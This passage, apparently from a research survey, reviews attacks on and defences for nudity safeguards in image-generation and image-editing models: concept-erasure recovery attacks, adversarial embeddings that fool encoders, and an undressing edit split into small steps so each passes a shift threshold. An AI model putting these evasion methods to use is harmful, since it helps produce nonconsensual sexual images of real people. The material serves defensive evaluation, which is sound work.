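A safeguard that works on ordinary requests may fail when users look for a way around it. CSTI's detection rate fell to 78.4% on one set of adversarial prompts. AdvPaint, the strongest immunisation method in BODYBENCH, lost most of its protection when the attacker edited a larger region than the owner had expected. Researchers have studied evasion most closely for concept erasure, where they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the erased concept back.

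### Why erased concepts return

Most erasure methods weaken the link between certain words and a kind of picture. The model can keep the ability to draw such pictures, and an input that does not depend on those words may make it draw one.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, ran seven attacks on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a concept had been erased. Six attacks use altered prompts or learned embeddings, and the seventh, TINA+, uses no text. After erasure with ESD, only 2.5% of ordinary nudity prompts still produced recognisable nudity, but TINA+ recovered it in 39.0% of cases. TINA+ succeeded in 42.4% of cases on the original model, so ESD had left nearly all of the model's visual ability to produce nudity intact. STEREO, which trains the model against adversarial inputs, held the other six attacks to 1.1% or less, but TINA+ still succeeded in 47.5% of cases.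 When the erased concept was a celebrity's face, STEREO stopped all six, but TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases.

This weakness matters for photo editing, because an editor takes much of its content from the uploaded picture. It fits the earlier finding that ESD barely reduced nudity when the reference image was already nude. But nudification starts from a clothed photograph, and no one appears to have published a test of whether an erased model's removed content can be recovered on that task.

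### How far erasure reaches related words

Even on the text side, erasing one word may leave its relatives intact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, erased "nudity" and measured what happened to "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". They treat the noise that the model predicts for a word at the noisiest step, T, as the word's position. With ε\* as the original model, ε as the erased one, and cⱼ′ as an adversarial version of the word cⱼ, they define three distances:

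d₀ = ‖ε\*(z_T, cᵢ) − ε\*(z_T, cⱼ)‖²

d₁ = ‖ε(z_T, cᵢ) − ε\*(z_T, cⱼ)‖²

d₂ = ‖ε(z_T, cᵢ) − ε(z_T, cⱼ′)‖²

The first measure shows how closely the original model relates two words. The second shows how far erasure has moved the prediction for a word. For example, if the prediction for "nudity" goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4), its d₁ is 3² + 4² = 25. The third compares a word with an adversarial prompt inside the erased model.

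In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" lie close together and the other three words lie further away. After ESD, d₁ had grown for "nudity" and "naked" but had changed little for the others. A bound that Li and colleagues prove helps to explain this. If the original prediction for the erased word is a squared distance Δ from the training target, and training brings the new prediction to within δ of that target, then

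d₁ ≥ (√Δ − √δ)²

With Δ = 100 and δ = 4, the word must have moved by at least (10 − 2)² = 64. The bound applies only to the word used in training, not to "sexual" or "erotic".

The third distance, d₂, stayed small for all five words, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of vulnerability. This interpretation makes sense only if the erased word still carries some of the concept, since a prompt that behaves like a successfully erased word should be harmless. In their test it did, as the ESD model produced nudity for 20.4% of the prompts before any attack and for 76.1% under an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk.

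AEGIS replaces the word "nudity" as ESD's training target with a learned embedding near the centre of the related words. This change alone cut the attack success rate from 76.1% to 26.1%. The full method also trains against adversarial prompts. It pulls the weights back towards their original values when erasure would move them too far, so it needs no collection of harmless pictures to protect.

### What robustness costs

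The table shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, along with the usual measures of ordinary pictures. SalUn is an erasure method that retrains only the weights that most influence the concept.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.1 | 30.9 |
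| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 30.3 |

UCE keeps ordinary pictures almost unchanged but gives little protection. SalUn protects well, but its FID is twice the original model's. AEGIS avoids most of this trade-off, although its lead over SalUn under UnlearnDiffAtk is less than three percentage points. Li and colleagues also give two different figures for ESD under that attack, 76.1% and 73.2%, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

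Robust erasure also takes a lot of computing time. Methods of this kind alternate between finding inputs that still bring back the concept and training the model against them. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that searches using fewer random samples find weaker examples. The resulting pictures had a CLIP score of 26.2 for a description of a nude body with 100 samples per search, 23.4 with ten and 22.6 with one. Training on weaker examples leaves more of the concept in the model.

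Their own method, S-GRACE, uses one sample and adds a term that keeps the input close in meaning to the concept. Erasure then takes about four minutes. The extra term raised the one-sample CLIP score from 22.6 to 23.4, but this may overstate the improvement because the term itself rewards similarity in CLIP's text space. Closeness to the pictures from the full search barely changed, rising from 0.558 to 0.560.

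### Redirecting the text encoder

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, leave the image network alone and retrain only the first block of the text encoder. Their method, HiRM, chooses the changes by their effect on the encoder's last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt comes together. One version, HiRM-R, moves the output for the erased words towards random vectors. For nudity, the other version, HiRM-S, moves it towards

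s = z − v

where z is the representation of a nudity-related prompt and v is the difference between prompts with and without the word "naked". This v is a concept direction from matched pairs, like the one in the shift rule, but it comes from text instead of pictures.

Lee and colleagues ran two recovery tests on ten objects and three art styles. In one, the model with the concept erased completes pictures that the original model began, and in the other, the tester adds noise during generation. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, and how often it recognised objects the model should have kept.

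| Method | Erased object, begun pictures | Erased object, added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (cross-attention only) | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| HiRM-S | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

HiRM-S lost far less protection than UCE or ESD and preserved unrelated objects best. STEREO resisted recovery even better but did much more damage to them. Because HiRM does not change the image network, its success in these tests must come from how the model processes the prompt. An attack without text, such as TINA+, would be a harder test, but Xiang and colleagues did not include HiRM in their tests of this kind.

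For nudity, which these recovery tests did not cover, Lee and colleagues used adversarial prompts. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against HiRM-S in about 1% of cases, but UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts its prompts to the model under attack, succeeded in 19.0%. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often against UCE (35.2%) and ESD (74.7%). HiRM-S lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.5 to 30.6, about as much as UCE did, while ESD lowered it only to 31.3.

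Combining a defence in the text encoder with erasure in the image network can block more attacks than either does alone. On FLUX.1 [dev], one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 41.1% of the time against ESD and 37.9% against HiRM-R. Using both defences lowered the rate to 12.6% and barely changed the CLIP score. HiRM-R alone may do worse on FLUX because the model has a second text encoder, which HiRM does not alter.

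### Redirecting the picture

VisualErase acts on the visual trajectory, the series of latents through which noise becomes a picture. Xiang and colleagues made 109 pairs of nude and clothed pictures by having an inpainting model add clothes and then restoring every pixel outside the edited region. Let b be the latent of a nude picture and a that of its clothed version. Training adds noise ε to b as usual, which gives zₜ, but the target is the noise prediction that would make a the finished latent:

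ε_target = (zₜ − √αₜ · a) / √(1 − αₜ) = ε + [√αₜ / √(1 − αₜ)] · (b − a)

The last term is the shift from the clothed latent to the nude one, scaled for the noise level, so the model learns to treat the nudity as noise and remove it. Suppose one value in the latent is 4 for the nude picture and 1 for the clothed one, with √αₜ = 0.8, √(1 − αₜ) = 0.6 and ε = 1. The noisy value is 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8, and the target is (3.8 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 5. A model that predicts 5 estimates the clean value as (3.8 − 0.6 × 5) / 0.8 = 1, which is the clothed value.

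The model learns this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. An experiment on Van Gogh's style suggests that the empty prompt provides most of the protection. TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time after training with the picture's prompt alone, 2% with the empty prompt alone, and 0% with both. Training with both also raised FID to 22.0, but adding a loss that keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures the same as before lowered it to 14.7.

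### How the judge changes the recovery rate

Xiang and colleagues noticed that NudeNet often flagged pictures without visible nudity, including male torsos, suits of armour and puppets. They built a stricter judge that counts a picture only if it shows recognisable genitals, anus, bare buttocks or female breasts. It combines a vision-language model's answers to two questions with NudeNet's confidence score. The next table gives attack success rates under both judges.

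| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | TINA+, strict | TINA+, NudeNet | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.8% | 100% | 42.4% | 100% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 5.6% | 76.1% | 39.0% | 86.4% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| SalUn | 0% | 13.4% | 47.5% | 73.7% | 31.1 | 23.7 |
| STEREO | 0% | 25.4% | 47.5% | 97.5% | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 30.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

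For VisualErase under UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases and the strict judge flagged none. Counting every NudeNet detection therefore overstates recovery, perhaps by a lot. The AEGIS and HiRM results for nudity may be overstated in the same way, since ESD's rate of about 75% in those tests is close to its NudeNet rate here and far from its strict rate of 5.6%.

The strict judge, in contrast, probably undercounts nudity. On the 83 labelled pictures that Xiang and colleagues used to set its thresholds, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 with nudity. It also ignores underwear, swimwear and suggestive poses by design, so a score of 0% is no evidence about most of the edits that Grok's users requested.

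VisualErase has a large advantage under TINA+ with either judge. It has no advantage under UnlearnDiffAtk, where its results are indistinguishable from those of STEREO and SalUn with the strict judge and worse than both with NudeNet. It lowers picture quality modestly, raising FID slightly and leaving the CLIP score unchanged. Some of its outputs have a blur over the body where the other defences' outputs have clothes, and this blur would be conspicuous in an edited photograph.

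### Images that match an embedding without its content

An attacker can also target the encoder that measures the change. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, altered on average fewer than 1% of the colour values in white images so that each image's embedding matched a chosen target. A person sees only scattered specks. When the target was the caption for an object class, the images' average CLIP similarity to that caption was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class and 0.176 for a plain white image. The chosen caption ranked first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The method also worked on DINOv3, where the rate was 85.8%.

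An embedding can therefore indicate content that the picture does not have, and a threshold on a shift between two embeddings cannot guarantee anything about the pictures. Suppose a manipulation adds a to the upload's score and takes b off the result's score. The measured shift is then

s = s_true − (a + b)

and the rule is certain to catch only edits with a true shift of at least τ + a + b. In the toy example with a clean concept direction, putting a clothed person in swimwear has a true shift of 3 and the threshold is 2. If a + b is 1.5, the measured shift is 1.5 and the edit passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch it again, but many harmless edits could exceed so low a limit. With the flawed direction in the earlier example, merely brightening a beach photograph scored 0.6.

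This is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues tested image retrieval, not edits. Their method also needed a plain background and almost never worked when they started from dense random noise. A photograph lies somewhere between a plain background and noise. However, MIRAGE has moved the embeddings of real photographs far enough towards sexual content for commercial services to refuse them. In an editor, the upload's score is easier to manipulate than the result's, because the user supplies the upload and the operator's software produces the result.

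Measuring the shift with a second encoder should make evasion harder. Gupta and colleagues made images that matched a target in CLIP, but these matched it in DINOv3 only 0.6% of the time, and even between two versions of CLIP the rate was 1.1%. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate on CLIP from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping the images to 90% cut it to 4.7%. An operator could therefore compress both pictures in the same way and measure the shift with two encoders. But Gupta and colleagues did not design their images to survive such changes, and MIRAGE's perturbations did survive ordinary compression.

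### A large edit in small steps

A user can also evade the rule by dividing a large change into small ones, as described in the section on measuring shifts. On the same toy scale, a clothed person scores 1, a person in swimwear 4 and a nude 7, and the rule blocks a shift of 2 or more. The table shows how the scores add up when a user undresses someone in four equal steps.

| Step | Score before | Score after | Shift from previous picture | Shift from first upload |
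|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 6 |

Every step passes a comparison with the previous picture, while a comparison with the first upload blocks the second step.

However, if someone uploads the picture that scores 2.5 as a new image, the operator may no longer be able to link it to the original. In that case, the rule permits results up to 4.5 instead of 3. Each further loss of history raises the limit again.

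An operator could store the embeddings of its own outputs and check whether a new upload matches one of them. This would restore the first baseline, but it requires keeping data about users' pictures and doesn't help if the earlier edit happened on another service. Kim, Baek and Park's watermark could in principle work across services, since it stores an approximate embedding of the original in the picture itself. But every service would have to add and read the watermark, and it would have to survive each edit.

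Matching by face would be too broad. An operator that kept the lowest score for each face would compare a woman's beach photograph with her earlier office portrait and refuse to brighten the beach photograph. Counting the edits that were almost blocked for each account seems more practical. Repeat users were responsible for more than half of the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, so a limit on repeated small shifts might catch a good share of the abuse, though a user with several accounts would escape it.

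### Uploads that already score high

When an upload scores high, the limit on the result rises with that score, which has the same effect as a lost history. The upload may score high because it shows swimwear, it is an intermediate picture from an earlier edit, or someone has manipulated its embedding.

An absolute output check puts a ceiling on this. The operator blocks an edit if

s ≥ τ or f(y) · u ≥ A

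The following table applies this combined rule with τ = 2 and A = 6.

| Edit | Upload score | Output score | Shift | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed photo stripped in one step | 1 | 7 | 6 | Blocks |
| Last step of a divided undressing, history lost | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 | Blocks |
| Clothed photo put in swimwear, second of two steps, history lost | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Allows, wrongly |
| Clothed photo with a manipulated score put in swimwear | 3 | 4 | 1 | Allows, wrongly |
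| Swimwear made more revealing | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | Allows, wrongly |
| Beach photo brightened | 4 | 4 | 0 | Allows |
| Nude artwork restored | 7 | 7 | 0 | Blocks, wrongly |

The output check stops the user from reaching nudity, whatever the earlier edits. Below the check's ceiling, the operator still depends on the shift alone, and all three missed edits end there. They make clothing more revealing without nudity, which is the most common kind of abuse in the Grok conversations. Lowering A to 4 would catch all three but would also block the brightened beach photograph.

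The output check also repeats the output classifier's mistake on the restored artwork. An operator must always block sexual images of children, but could send other edits that fail only the output check to a vision-language judge, along with the images from before and after the edit. A manipulation that lowers the output's score would weaken both halves of the rule, which is a reason to use a different model for the output check, such as a body-part detector.

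### Models on the user's own machine

All of these checks depend on the operator running the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can remove the checks and retrain the model. The attacks on erased models described above leave the weights unchanged, so their success rates do not measure how well erasure would withstand further training.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, measured this kind of use on a 4chan board where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual images from them. In the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 nonconsensual sexual items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos). The video count is approximate because they included every video their software could process, after finding that over 98% of a random sample of 200 qualified.

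Open-weight models generated much of this material. Cui and colleagues attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, on which researchers test most erasure methods, and 66.5% of the videos to a single open-weight video model. These shares exclude 2,363 real photographs in which only the clothing had been changed, because the detector could not reliably identify the model used. The study therefore does not show which tools produced the pictures closest to nudification in the strict sense.

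People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the difference is because one of the main sites in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities. The automated classifier that separated the two groups was right for 88 of 100 test images. Still, private individuals appear to be common targets on a board where users can ask for anyone.

Removing harmful models from public hosts has had limited effect. Users of the board shared links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, nearly all of them through one archive. 63.0% of the models shared there were still available after being deleted from their original host at least once.

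The site where such a picture appears usually has only the edited image. Unless the original carried a watermark like Kim, Baek and Park's, the site has to rely on an output classifier or a report from the victim.
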